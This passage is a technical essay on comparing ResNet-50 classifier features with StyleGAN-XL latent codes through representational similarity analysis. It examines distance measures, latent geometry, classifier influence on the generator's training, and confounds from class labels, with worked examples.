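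which is 0.5 if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are equal, while their Pearson correlation is about 0. This is the best argument for Pearson correlation in R. It is weaker than it looks, because the final step of RSA ignores any constant that all pairs share. The offset distorts the score only if it differs from pair to pair, for example because some images activate a few units strongly and others activate many units weakly.

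Centring across units also doesn't fix a more common problem. Some units are active for nearly every image and others for almost none, and this shared pattern raises all the Pearson correlations. Subtracting each unit's mean over the images, as linear CKA does, removes the pattern. Cosine similarity computed on these centred features doesn't change if one rotates the space or adds the same vector to every image's features. But the similarity of two images then depends on which other images are in the set.

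In a classifier, the length of the feature vector affects how confident the prediction is. The final layer computes weighted sums of the features, so doubling all the features doubles the class scores, apart from the constants that the layer adds. With two classes and scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives the winning class a probability of 0.73. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 raises that probability to 0.88 without changing the predicted label. Euclidean distance keeps this difference in length, while correlation and cosine similarity discard it.

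Euclidean distance depends on the length of the feature vectors, so it can rate pictures of different things as more alike than pictures of the same thing. Suppose one unit responds to snouts and another to mushroom caps. Two clear pictures of dogs have features $(6,1)$ and $(6,3)$, a faint picture of a dog has $(1,0)$, and a faint picture of a mushroom has $(0,1)$. The clear dogs are 2 apart, but the faint dog and faint mushroom are only 1.41 apart because both lie near the origin. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, is 0.96 for the clear dogs and 0 for the faint pair.

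Cosine similarity on centred features seems the better choice for R if the only question is which features two images share. However, a linking network receives the whole feature vector, including its length, and a stronger activation generally produces a different style code. Euclidean distance omits less of the information the network will use, so it seems better suited to judging whether the network is likely to work.

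### The origin and the class mean in W

The zero point of R means that no unit is active. The zero point of W has no comparable meaning. Each layer of the synthesis network multiplies the style code by a matrix $A$ and adds a constant vector $\beta$. If one adds a vector $m$ to every style code and replaces $\beta$ by $\beta-Am$, the result is

$$A(w+m)+\beta-Am=Aw+\beta,$$

and the pictures stay the same. Cosine similarity measures angles as seen from the origin, so this shift can change it at will.

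Suppose that the mean style code of a class is $(10,0)$ and that two images of the class have the codes $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.98 when measured from the origin, so they look almost identical, but −1 when measured from the class mean. Their Euclidean distance is 2 in either case. Using cosine similarity in W therefore requires choosing a reference point. Subtracting the mean of all the codes preserves the differences between classes, while subtracting each class's own mean removes them.

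Truncation is a further complication. Sauer and colleagues describe it as moving a sampled style code towards the mean style code of its class, in the hope of a more typical picture. With $\bar w_c$ for the class mean and $\psi$ for a number between 0 and 1,

$$w'=\bar w_c+\psi\,(w-\bar w_c).$$

For two images of the same class the means cancel, so truncation multiplies all within-class distances by $\psi$ but leaves the distances between class means unchanged. With $\psi=0.5$ the two codes in the example move to $(10,0.5)$ and $(10,-0.5)$, only 1 apart, while the mean of another class at $(0,10)$ is still 14.1 from the mean of the first. This makes the classes stand out more in W. The images also become more typical of their class, so the same probably happens in R. A higher RSA score after truncation could come from this change alone. Sauer and colleagues found that truncation doesn't increase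 the precision of StyleGAN-XL, a measure of how realistic its images are, so there is little reason to truncate here.

### When latent distance follows visible change

Even with a sensible reference point, equal distances in W need not correspond to equally large changes in the picture. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) studied this problem in variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative models that include a network for turning images into latent codes. In its example of a latent space of handwritten zeros and ones, a zero and a one lie close together on either side of the class boundary, while two examples of the same digit lie far apart, so straight-line distance suggests that the two different digits are more alike.

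Their solution is to measure distance by how much the output changes. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to each latent coordinate. For a small step $\delta$ from $w$,

$$\lVert G_s(w+\delta)-G_s(w)\rVert^2\approx\delta^\top H\,\delta,\qquad H=J^\top J.$$

The matrix $H$ is the metric that the generator induces on its latent space. The distance between two codes that are far apart is the total length, under $H$, of the small steps along the shortest path between them.

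Arvanitidis and colleagues then clustered the latent codes of handwritten digits, once with straight-line distance and once with the induced metric, and scored how well the clusters matched the digits. The induced metric raised the score from 77.6% to 94.3% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 77.8% to 89.5% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9. Part of this gain may not carry over to StyleGAN, because the metric uses the VAE's estimate of its own uncertainty to lengthen paths through empty regions, and StyleGAN's generator doesn't output such an estimate.

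*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports that the surfaces VAEs learned from photographs of faces and house numbers had surprisingly little curvature, and that straight lines in the latent space were close to the shortest paths. This is reassuring, but the latent axes could still have different scales. On a flat map with different north–south and east–west scales, straight lines are still the shortest routes, but measuring them with a ruler gives the wrong distances.

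Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, found this kind of stretching in every GAN they tested, including StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. They computed $H$ at many points in each latent space, using the image-difference measure LPIPS in place of pixel distance. They split each $H$ into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), whose eigenvalues measure how fast the image changes along them. The table shows how many of the 512 directions account for 99% of the eigenvalue total in the noise space Z and in W.

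| Generator | Directions in Z | Directions in W |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, faces | 12 | 124 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, 512 pixels | 7 | 153 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, 256 pixels | 13 | 157 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | 8 | 23 |

W is much more even than the noise space, which is another reason to prefer it for RSA, but it is still far from uniform, especially for cats. The directions with small eigenvalues matter very little to a viewer. In a test with 185 participants and four GANs, 48.5% reported any change when Wang and Ponce moved an image along the weakest directions, compared with 93.5% for the strongest directions, even though the steps along the strongest directions were five to ten times smaller.

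StyleGAN-XL's path length penalty should make the axes more equal, but Sauer and colleagues switched it on only after the first 200,000 training images because training was unstable with it from the start. Its effect may be limited anyway. According to Wang and Ponce, the penalty discourages differences between random directions in how fast the image changes. A random direction in a 512-dimensional space is a mixture of all the eigenvectors, so its speed is close to the average of the eigenvalues. The variance of the speed across random directions is only $2/(n+2)$ of the variance of the eigenvalues, or 1/257 for $n=512$. The penalty can therefore be small while a few directions still dominate. The table fits this explanation, with StyleGAN2, which has the penalty, needing about 155 directions for faces, compared with 124 for StyleGAN, which lacks it. But the two generators differ in other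 ways, and Wang and Ponce did not test StyleGAN-XL.

A simplified calculation shows what uneven axes could do to an RSA score. Suppose that 64 of the 512 directions change the image, all equally, that the other 448 don't change it at all, and that the differences between style codes are spread evenly over all 512. The squared distance between two codes is then a sum of 512 independent terms of equal variance, and only 64 of these terms count towards the squared change in the image. Across pairs of images, the two sums correlate at

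$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{512\times 64}}=\sqrt{\frac{64}{512}}\approx 0.35.$$

Most of the variation in latent distance would be unrelated to the picture. A classifier could therefore track the visible differences between images perfectly and still have a low RSA score with W. The correlation of 0.35 isn't an estimate for StyleGAN-XL, because real style codes are not spread this evenly and large differences between classes would raise it.

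Cosine similarity has the same weakness. If the direction $(1,0)$ makes a face smile and $(0,1)$ changes nothing, then $(1,3)$ also makes it smile, although its cosine similarity with $(1,0)$ is only 0.32. For this reason, Wang and Ponce warn that the angle between two latent directions may not show how similar their effects are.

One can correct for the stretching by using the metric itself. Wang and Ponce found that it is fairly consistent across W, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 on a log scale between different points, so a single average matrix $\bar H$ is a reasonable approximation. The corrected squared distance between two codes is $(w_i-w_j)^\top\bar H\,(w_i-w_j)$. It also solves the problem of arbitrary axes. If one replaces every code $w$ by $Mw$ and adjusts the generator, then $J$ becomes $JM^{-1}$, and

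$$(M\delta)^\top(JM^{-1})^\top(JM^{-1})(M\delta)=\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta.$$

The corrected distance is the same for all generators that differ only by such a change.

Correcting latent distances by their effect on the image has two drawbacks. With LPIPS, the distances in W would already contain information from a classifier similar to the one under comparison. This is easy to avoid, because Wang and Ponce obtained nearly the same matrices for three GANs with two measures that use no neural network (the entries correlated at 0.94 to 0.99). The second drawback is harder to avoid. The more one corrects the distances, the more the RSA score compares the classifier with the images rather than with W, whose actual coordinates a linking network has to predict.

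### Distance along a single direction

There is better evidence that distance in W is meaningful if one looks at one property at a time. Nitzan, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *LARGE*, used StyleGAN's latent space to measure properties of photographs, such as the angle of a head or a person's age. They took a latent direction $n$ that changes the property and computed the signed distance of an image's code from a plane perpendicular to it:

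$$s=w\cdot n+b.$$

A straight-line fit to this distance explained 92% of the variation in the sideways angle of a head ($R^2=0.92$). Polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 5 did no better, even with 1,000 labelled images. With 20 labelled faces, the method estimated age with an average error of 7.46 years. A specialised network needed about 20,000 labelled faces to reach 7.59 years.

Nitzan and colleagues also applied the procedure to the features of a small ResNet that they trained to sort images into two groups by the property in question. In all their experiments, distances in that feature space predicted the property less well than distances in the generator's space. Training a classifier to separate left-facing from right-facing heads does little to preserve the exact angle in its features, and training on ImageNet does even less to preserve pose. For such properties, W may therefore contain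 a graded scale that R has compressed.

The linear relation doesn't extend to the distance between two arbitrary codes. That distance combines differences in head angle, age, hair and every other property into one sum of squares, where the weight of each property depends on the length of its axis in W. Nitzan and colleagues had a similar problem. When they inverted real photographs, they used a separate style code for each layer of the generator, and had to weight the layers by their importance for a given property because some layers hardly affect it. They also doubt that the linear relation holds for every property.

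### Whitened distances

Neuroscientists have a general method for dealing with unequal and correlated axes, which they call whitening. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the measurement errors across channels. Multiplying every pattern by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives the errors equal variance in all directions and makes them uncorrelated. According to *Representational models*, Euclidean distance between whitened patterns is the same as Mahalanobis distance between the original ones:

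$$d_M^2(x_i,x_j)=(x_i-x_j)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-x_j).$$

*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compares the reliability of such distances with that of correlation distance and classification accuracy. *Representational models* recommends a version of Mahalanobis distance that uses independent measurements to correct for noise, and describes it as more reliable and easier to interpret than the alternatives.

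A trained network has no measurement errors from which to estimate $\Sigma$. The simplest alternative is the covariance of the features or codes over all images. Mahalanobis distance is then unaffected by any invertible linear change of the space, because if $w$ becomes $Mw$, then $\Sigma$ becomes $M\Sigma M^\top$, and the factors of $M$ cancel. Two generators that produce the same pictures from codes that differ only by a stretch or rotation would therefore receive the same score.

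But whitening gives every direction equal weight, including those in which the images hardly differ and those that have no visible effect. It also needs many images. If the number of images, $n$, is at most one more than the number of dimensions, and the images don't happen to lie in a smaller subspace, whitening makes the squared distance between every pair $2(n-1)$, which leaves no geometry to compare. This happens with up to 2,049 images in R and up to 513 in W, and a reliable estimate takes considerably more.

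A milder version divides each unit by its own standard deviation over the images and ignores the correlations between units. This suits R quite well, because the order and scale of R's units are arbitrary and Euclidean distance on the rescaled features doesn't depend on either. However, a unit that is active for only a few images can gain a lot of influence. In W the axes can also rotate, so rescaling individual coordinates isn't enough, and W needs either full whitening or the generator's metric. After preparing each space in its own way, one can use Euclidean distance in both.

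Measurement error does return when the images are real photographs, because inversion only approximates their style codes. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that noise inflates distances by different amounts if some items are noisier than others. Photographs that are hard to invert could therefore appear too far from everything else. The usual remedy in neuroscience would work here too: run the inversion twice from different starting points and, for each pair of images, take the inner product of the two difference vectors,

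$$\big(w_i^{(1)}-w_j^{(1)}\big)\cdot\big(w_i^{(2)}-w_j^{(2)}\big).$$

Independent errors cancel on average. Errors that both runs share, for example because the generator can't produce the object at all, would remain.

### When two measures agree or disagree

Running RSA with more than one within-space measure takes little compute, and disagreement between the measures is often informative. Wehrheim and colleagues used both correlation and Euclidean distance for ResNet-50 and StyleGAN-XL. If the score is high with cosine similarity and low with Euclidean distance, the likely cause is vector length. Images may differ in how strongly they activate the classifier without any corresponding difference in W. Repeating the Euclidean analysis with all vectors scaled to length 1 would test this. If only Euclidean distance gives a high score, the match between the two networks may mainly reflect which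 images are faint or unusual, and less what the images contain.

If Pearson correlation and cosine similarity give different scores, the likely cause is the mean across units, which only Pearson correlation subtracts. In R, this mean is probably the offset from non-negative activations. In W, one can rotate the style codes at random several times and recompute the Pearson matrix each time. If the score changes, it depends on the axes and one shouldn't interpret it. A high score that disappears after whitening suggests that the agreement lies in a few directions with large variance. If whitening raises the score, the spaces may hold similar information but weight it differently.

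Agreement between similarity measures can be weak evidence for a result. If all vectors in a space have nearly the same length, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank the pairs almost identically, by the law of cosines. An analyst should therefore check the spread of lengths before treating the second result as confirmation. Measures that differ more will also agree if the images fall into well-separated classes, because images in the same class are then closer than images in different classes under almost any measure.

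## What did the direct test of ResNet-50 against StyleGAN-XL find?

Wehrheim and colleagues ran two checks on the spaces R and W before fitting their linking network. One tested whether images cluster by class in both spaces, and the other compared the spaces with RSA. They ran both checks 100 times, each time with five random ImageNet classes. Both checks suggested a match, but with only five classes per run, much of the agreement could come from the classes being well separated.

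### Clustering by class

For the clustering check, Wehrheim and colleagues ran k-means separately on the classifier features and the style codes. K-means sorts points into a chosen number of groups, here five, without using their labels. It starts with five centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The result depends on the starting centres, so the team used 20 different sets of them. They then compared the clusters with the true classes using the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

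The ARI counts pairs of images. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share a class, $B$ the number that share a cluster, $S$ the number that share both, and $N$ the number of all pairs. A random grouping with clusters of the same sizes would produce $E = AB/N$ shared pairs on average, and

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}.$$

The index is 1 if the clusters match the classes exactly and about 0 for a random grouping. For example, given 100 images from each of five classes, k-means might recover two classes perfectly, merge two others into one cluster and split the last into two equal clusters. Then $A = 24{,}750$, $B = 32{,}250$, $S = 22{,}250$ and $N = 124{,}750$, so the ARI is 0.72.

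Wehrheim and colleagues found clustering by class in both spaces and concluded that R and W separate classes to a similar degree. They plot the ARI values but don't give the exact numbers.

W must contain some class structure, because the synthesis network gets no separate class label and relies on the style code to specify the class. The classes need not form compact clusters, however, since they could differ only along directions in which W varies little, where k-means would miss them. The result is evidence against that possibility for the classes tested.

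But the ARI doesn't depend on how the classes are arranged relative to one another. Both spaces could score 1 even if foxes lay next to dogs in R and next to trucks in W. RSA can detect this kind of mismatch.

### The RSA scores

For each set of five classes, Wehrheim and colleagues computed a correlation matrix and a Euclidean distance matrix in each space. They then flattened the matrices and correlated those of R with those of W. They describe the average scores as high for both measures, but again show them only in a plot. Neither the text nor the supplement gives a coefficient, so the scores can't be compared exactly with those from other studies.

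The number of images is also unclear. According to the caption, "100 examples for five different ImageNet classes are sampled" in each repetition, which could mean 100 images per class (500 images and 124,750 pairs) or 100 images in total (4,950 pairs). The conference version by Wehrheim and colleagues has the same caption. The first reading seems more likely, because other experiments in the paper use 100 test images per class. Under either reading, about a fifth of the pairs are within-class if all classes contribute equally.

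The sample may also have included images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Wehrheim and colleagues mention filtering out misclassified images only for the set they used to train the linking network. Applying the same filter to this sample would probably have raised both the ARI in R and the RSA score.

The paper doesn't specify whether the between-matrix measure was Pearson or Spearman correlation, or whether the flattened matrices included the diagonal. The diagonal can matter more than its size suggests. Suppose that the off-diagonal distances have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in both spaces and a Pearson correlation of $\rho$. If a fraction $p$ of all entries are diagonal zeros, the correlation over the full matrix is

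$$\frac{\rho + p\,\mu^2/\sigma^2}{1 + p\,\mu^2/\sigma^2}.$$

$p$ is 1/100 with 100 images and 1/500 with 500. If the mean distance is five times the standard deviation, two spaces with unrelated distances ($\rho = 0$) would score 0.20 with 100 images and 0.05 with 500. So the diagonal alone would probably not produce a high score, but it could noticeably raise one if the sample was small.

The choice of classes is a more serious limitation. Each run uses five classes, which have only ten distances between their means, so it provides little evidence about which classes are neighbours. The 100 runs together cover at most 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs of ImageNet classes.

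Random classes also tend to be very different from one another, whereas most of the paper's later analyses concern five dog breeds. About 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so five random classes would all be dog breeds about once in 40,000 draws. The distances between breeds are presumably smaller, and fine details matter more. A high score on random classes therefore doesn't show that R and W also match on the breeds, though it would be easy to run the same test on them.

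### From the scores to a linear map

Wehrheim and colleagues interpret the high RSA score as a sign that the two spaces represent abstract concepts, such as ear shape or fur type, in a congruent way. From the clustering and the RSA together, they infer that simple, perhaps linear, models "may be adequate" for linking the spaces. In the paper's abstract, they write more confidently that a congruent semantic order enables a direct linear mapping. By then they had more evidence, because the linking network they trained had worked well on new generated images.

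The inference to abstract concepts is the weakest step. An RSA score over all pairs doesn't show which properties of the images produced it. The four-image example of dogs and mushrooms scored 0.95 even though its finer distances didn't match at all. Supporting a claim about ears or fur would require comparing images that differ mainly in those properties.

Wehrheim and colleagues acknowledge that because they use only generated images, they have to assume that classifiers use many of the features a GAN can generate. This is plausible for eyes and ears, but the method misses any feature that the classifier uses and the generator can't generate. Their analyses concentrate on classes that share a general body shape and differ in detail. They expect that a linking network for more diverse classes would reveal coarser features.

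They also say that the method does not yet work for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They attribute this to transformers encoding information by region, whereas W is not organised that way. They report no RSA score for a transformer, so it is unknown whether its geometry also differs from that of W or only the linking fails.

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube report RSA for only one classifier. Their *Supplementary Material* describes linking networks trained for three more: AlexNet, DenseNet-201 and IP-IRM, which has ResNet-50's architecture but was designed to learn features that vary independently. A linear link worked about as well as a non-linear one for all of them except DenseNet-201. RSA scores for all four classifiers would have shown whether DenseNet-201 also had the lowest score. If it did, that would have been some evidence that RSA can predict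 whether a linear link will work.

### Classifiers in the generator's training

Another possible reason for W to resemble R is that classifiers helped to train StyleGAN-XL. Sauer and colleagues used them to initialise the class embeddings, to process images for the discriminators, and to compute an additional loss.

They knew this could distort their evaluation, because the usual measures of image quality also rely on a classifier, and a generator trained with classifiers might do well on them for that reason alone. They repeated one measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), with a randomly initialised network. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images in a network's feature space, and lower values are better. At 256 by 256 pixels, StyleGAN-XL scored 7.06 on the random version, against 11.86 for the best diffusion model and 75.24 for BigGAN. This makes it unlikely that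 the image quality is an artefact of the classifiers, but it doesn't rule out an influence on the geometry of W.

### Class embeddings from EfficientNet-lite0

An early version of StyleGAN-XL without pretrained embeddings generated very similar images for each class, with a recall of only 0.004. Sauer and colleagues suspected that the class embeddings had collapsed during training. They replaced the embeddings' starting values with class means from EfficientNet-lite0, a small convolutional classifier. They computed these means by averaging the classifier's lowest-resolution feature maps over all image positions, then over the images of each class. Recall rose to 0.15 in a training run of the same length.

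ResNet-50 produces the vectors in R in the same way, by averaging its last feature maps over positions. The initial embedding of a class is therefore much like a class mean in R, but it comes from a different classifier, EfficientNet-lite0. Two terrier breeds that EfficientNet-lite0 represents similarly start with similar embeddings.

A learned linear projection $P$ reduces the embedding to 64 numbers, the same size as the noise vector, and the mapping network combines the two. If two classes have the embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$, their style codes for the same noise satisfy

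$$\lVert G_m(z, Pe_1) - G_m(z, Pe_2)\rVert \;\le\; L\,\lVert P(e_1 - e_2)\rVert,$$

where $L$ is the largest factor by which the mapping network can stretch a change in its class input. Unless $L$ is very large, classes with similar embeddings end up close together in W. The reverse doesn't follow, because the projection or the mapping network can also move dissimilar classes closer together.

The embeddings could therefore have given W a classifier's arrangement of classes. They have much less influence on differences between two images of the same class, because both images have the same embedding. Within a class, they can only affect how strongly the mapping network responds to the noise.

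### Discriminators with classifier features

In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator works on the image itself. StyleGAN-XL uses a method called Projected GAN, which first passes every image through pretrained networks whose weights stay fixed. Sauer and colleagues used two networks trained to classify images, EfficientNet-lite0 and the vision transformer DeiT-base. Random projections mix each network's features across channels and scales, and eight small discriminators use these mixed features to learn to tell real images from generated ones.

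The generator's training signal passes back through the two classifiers, so the generator has to reproduce the kinds of variation they respond to and is trained less strongly to reproduce other kinds. For example, if EfficientNet-lite0 responds strongly to ear shape, the generated dogs need a realistic mix of ear shapes, and W has to contain the information that distinguishes them.

This applies within classes as well as between them, so the discriminators could have influenced all of W's geometry. But they only constrain which images the generator makes, not how far apart the style codes are for a dog with pointed ears and a dog with floppy ears. Their effect on distances in W is therefore harder to predict than that of the class embeddings, and probably weaker.

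### The classification loss

Sauer and colleagues also added a loss that is low when DeiT-small, a smaller transformer, assigns a generated image to the intended class. If $p_i(I)$ is the probability it gives to class $i$ for the image $I$, and $c_i$ is 1 for the intended class and 0 for all others, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\sum_i c_i \log p_i(I).$$

They multiplied this loss by 8 and added it to the generator's other losses. The order of training makes it unlikely that the loss pushed the classes apart in W, even though it rewards images that are easy to classify.

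Sauer and colleagues first trained StyleGAN-XL to generate images of 16 by 16 pixels, then added layers for each higher resolution. They trained the mapping network only in the first stage and kept it fixed afterwards. They found that the classification loss worked well only above 32 by 32 pixels, and that at lower resolutions it led to mode collapse, a loss of variety in the images. The mapping network had therefore probably stopped changing before they switched the loss on.

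NVIDIA's *Synthetic Data Generation with StyleGAN-XL*, which documents the company's port of the model, fits this account. Its example configuration for the 16-by-16 stage sets the classification loss weight to zero and lists EfficientNet-lite0 and a version of DeiT-base for the discriminators. This is only indirect evidence about the original training run.

Even with a fixed mapping network, the loss could still have affected W if the class embeddings continued to train after the first stage. Sauer and colleagues don't state whether they fixed the embeddings too. If they didn't, the loss could have moved whole classes in W by changing the embedding $c$ in $w = G_m(z, c)$.

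The loss can also raise the RSA score without changing W, because it changes the images. In the training comparison by Sauer and colleagues, the loss raised the inception score from 56.72 to 86.21. This score is higher when a classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. Images that are easier for DeiT-small to classify are probably easier for ResNet-50 too, and their features then form tighter clusters in R. If W already has clear class clusters, tighter clusters in R tend to improve the match.

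The mapping network stopped training when the images were still 16 by 16 pixels, a size that can show the layout, the main colours and a rough shape, but not the texture of fur. The arrangement of codes in W therefore developed in response to coarse differences, plus whatever the class embeddings contributed. Later layers had to learn to draw fine details without any further change to the mapping network. ResNet-50 receives the finished image, so fine details can affect distances in R. This is a reason to expect a weaker match among similar dog breeds than among random classes.

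### How much of the match could W have inherited?

Sauer and colleagues allowed the embeddings and the projection to change during training so that they could specialise, so the final embeddings may differ a lot from the class means of EfficientNet-lite0. One could measure how far they moved by comparing the distances between the initial embeddings with those between the final ones. Even a large change would not rule out an influence from EfficientNet-lite0, because the discriminators that guided the change also used its features.

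ResNet-50 wasn't used to train the final StyleGAN-XL, so W can't have inherited its geometry directly. W could still have inherited similar geometry from another classifier, however, if the two classifiers represent images in similar ways. EfficientNet-lite0 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional networks that learned to separate the same ImageNet classes. When Sauer and colleagues added ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-lite0 in the discriminators, the FID fell from 19.51 to 16.16. Adding a vision transformer instead lowered it to 12.43, which they consider consistent with earlier findings that transformers and convolutional networks learn different representations. The smaller gain from ResNet-50 suggests, though it doesn't prove, that EfficientNet-lite0 already provided much of what ResNet-50 encodes.

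The case for inheritance is much weaker within a class. All variation among the style codes of one class comes from the noise vector $z$, which contains no information from a classifier. Wehrheim and colleagues note in the supplement that the same $z$ tends to produce similar viewpoints and features in different classes, so a dog and a cat from the same noise might both face left. The class embeddings can't explain a match between R and W on within-class differences like these, though the discriminators could explain part of it, since they influence which kinds of variation the generator learns.

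Inheritance could plausibly explain some of the agreement about which classes are close to each other, but it is a poor explanation for agreement within a class. Wehrheim and colleagues report only scores over all pairs, which combine both kinds of agreement.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would be to retrain StyleGAN-XL with random class embeddings, discriminators that use no classifier features, and no classification loss. The initial embeddings would have to be far enough apart to avoid the collapse that Sauer and colleagues saw. If this generator matched ResNet-50 as well as the original does, the match would not depend on inherited classifier information. If the score fell sharply while the images remained good, inheritance would be the likely explanation for the original match.

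Sauer and colleagues have already trained a series of intermediate versions, adding one change at a time. These versions could show where a match arises. They trained each one at 128 by 128 pixels for the equivalent of 15 days on one graphics processor.

| Version | Change from the previous version | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | StyleGAN3, the starting point | 53.57 | 15.30 |
| B | Projected GAN with EfficientNet-lite0, smaller noise vector | 22.98 | 57.62 |
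| C | Pretrained class embeddings | 20.91 | 35.79 |
| D | Progressive growing | 19.51 | 35.74 |
| E | Transformer features added to the discriminators | 12.43 | 56.72 |
| F | Classification loss (StyleGAN-XL) | 12.24 | 86.21 |

A jump in the RSA score between B and C would suggest that the embeddings matter. If the score rose between E and F, the main cause would probably be the clearer images, since the classification loss could hardly have changed the mapping network. But the early versions are poor controls. Version A's images are low quality, so ResNet-50 may not recognise what they show, and version B produces too little variety within each class.

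Another comparison in the same study is better suited to testing the effect of the discriminators. Sauer and colleagues trained one generator with EfficientNet-lite0 and the ordinary ResNet-50 in the discriminators. For another, they used a ResNet-50 trained on images without class labels. The two generators reached FIDs of 16.16 and 18.53, so their images are fairly similar in quality. If classifier features in the discriminators affect W, the first generator's W should match the ordinary ResNet-50's features more closely than the second's does.

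StyleGAN-XL's face generator would be a useful control and requires no retraining. Sauer and colleagues trained it on photographs of faces without class labels or the classification loss. It therefore has no class embeddings, and the discriminators are its only remaining source of classifier information. Wehrheim and colleagues linked a face generator of this kind to ResNet-50 classifiers for gender and ethnicity, but report no RSA for these pairs. A high RSA score would show that a match can arise without class embeddings or a classification loss, although only for faces.

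For the ImageNet model, one can test the embeddings statistically. Compute the mean of each of the 1,000 classes in R, in W and in the feature space of EfficientNet-lite0, then the distances between the class means in each space. Let $r_{RW}$, $r_{RE}$ and $r_{WE}$ be the Pearson correlations between the three sets of distances, with $E$ for EfficientNet-lite0. The partial correlation

$$r_{RW\cdot E} = \frac{r_{RW} - r_{RE}\,r_{WE}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RE}^2)(1 - r_{WE}^2)}}$$

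measures how far R and W still agree once one has removed the linear effect of EfficientNet-lite0's distances from both. With invented values of $r_{RW} = 0.6$, $r_{RE} = 0.8$ and $r_{WE} = 0.7$, it is only 0.09.

A clearly positive partial correlation would mean that the initial embeddings can't explain the whole match between the classes. A value near zero would be ambiguous, because W may have inherited its arrangement of classes from EfficientNet-lite0, or all three networks may have learned the same arrangement from the photographs. Distinguishing these two cases would require a generator trained without classifiers.

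No later study seems to have repeated the test of ResNet-50 against StyleGAN-XL or carried out these controls. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest related evidence. It fitted linear maps between the latent spaces of VAEs, GANs, diffusion models and normalizing flows (generators built from invertible steps). For models that performed well, the maps preserved most of the visual information, even between latent spaces of different sizes. None of these types of model needs a classifier for training, so some of the match between R and W plausibly comes from the images and not from the classifiers used to train StyleGAN-XL.

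## Is the correlation more than class labels and chance?

An RSA score over all pairs of images combines three kinds of agreement between R and W:

- **Class separation:** images of different classes lie farther apart than images of the same class.
- **Class arrangement:** the same classes are neighbours in both spaces, so foxes lie near dogs and far from trucks in each.
- **Within-class variation:** the same images of one class lie close together in both spaces, for example two foxes seen from the side.

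A linking network that shows how one classifier unit changes a fungus's cap depends on within-class variation. Class separation is much easier to obtain, because ResNet-50's training rewards it and StyleGAN-XL's style codes must specify the class.

### What class labels alone can produce

Suppose that two spaces share class separation and nothing else. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if images $i$ and $j$ belong to different classes and 0 if they belong to the same class. Within-class distances scatter around one mean and between-class distances around another. Take the standard deviation of this scatter, the residual spread, as the unit of distance in each space. Then

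$$D^R_{ij} = m_R + d\,g_{ij} + e^R_{ij}, \qquad D^W_{ij} = m_W + d\,g_{ij} + e^W_{ij},$$

where $d$ is the gap between the mean between-class distance and the mean within-class distance, and the residuals $e$ have variance 1. The model assumes that $d$ is the same in both spaces and that the residuals of one space are independent of those of the other.

If a share $p$ of all pairs is between-class, $g$ has variance $q = p(1-p)$. The two matrices have only the term $d\,g$ in common, so their covariance is $d^2q$. Each has variance $1 + d^2q$, and the Pearson score is

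$$r = \frac{d^2 q}{1 + d^2 q}.$$

With five classes of 100 images each, 100,000 of the 124,750 image pairs are between classes, so $p \approx 0.80$ and $q \approx 0.16$. The first row of this table shows how the score then depends on $d$, and the other rows show the same for more classes of the same size.

| Number of classes | $d=3$ | $d=5$ | $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
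| 50 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

With five classes, a score of 0.8 or 0.9 is therefore possible even if the two spaces agree only on the labels. With 1,000 classes, almost every pair is between-class, so the labels explain very little of the variation in distance. Wehrheim and colleagues used five random classes per run, which is close to the worst case.

The gap can differ between the two spaces. If the gaps are $d_R$ and $d_W$, the score is $d_R d_W q/\sqrt{(1+d_R^2q)(1+d_W^2q)}$. With five classes, a classifier with $d_R = 10$ and a generator with $d_W = 3$ would score 0.74. Both gaps are easy to measure from the matrices, so anyone who reports an RSA score can also report the score that the labels alone would give.

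Spearman correlation limits the effect of the labels. Rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. Even if every within-class distance is smaller than every between-class distance, the mean ranks of the two groups differ by only 1/2. The labels then contribute a covariance of $q/4$, and the score is

$$\frac{q/4}{1/12} = 3q,$$

or 0.48 with five classes. A Spearman score well above 0.48 in this design would show that the spaces share more than class separation. It could still come entirely from class arrangement.

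To include class arrangement, let $t$ be the standard deviation of the mean distances between classes, again in units of residual spread. Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation of these mean distances across the two spaces, and $\rho_e$ the correlation of what remains. If all classes are equally compact,

$$r = \frac{d^2q + p\,t^2\rho_c + \rho_e}{d^2q + p\,t^2 + 1}.$$

With five classes, $d = 5$ and $t = 2$, the score is 0.49 if only class separation agrees and 0.88 if the class arrangement also matches perfectly. Raising $\rho_e$ from 0 to 0.5 then adds only 0.06, so the overall score is barely affected by the kind of agreement that a linking network most needs.

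Five classes give only ten class-to-class distances, and these are also a weak test of whether the two spaces arrange the classes similarly. If the distances were independent, their correlation between two unrelated spaces would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance.

### RSA within each class

The most direct control is to compute RSA separately for each class and average the results. A hundred images of one class still give 4,950 pairwise distances, and these don't depend on how the classes are separated or arranged.

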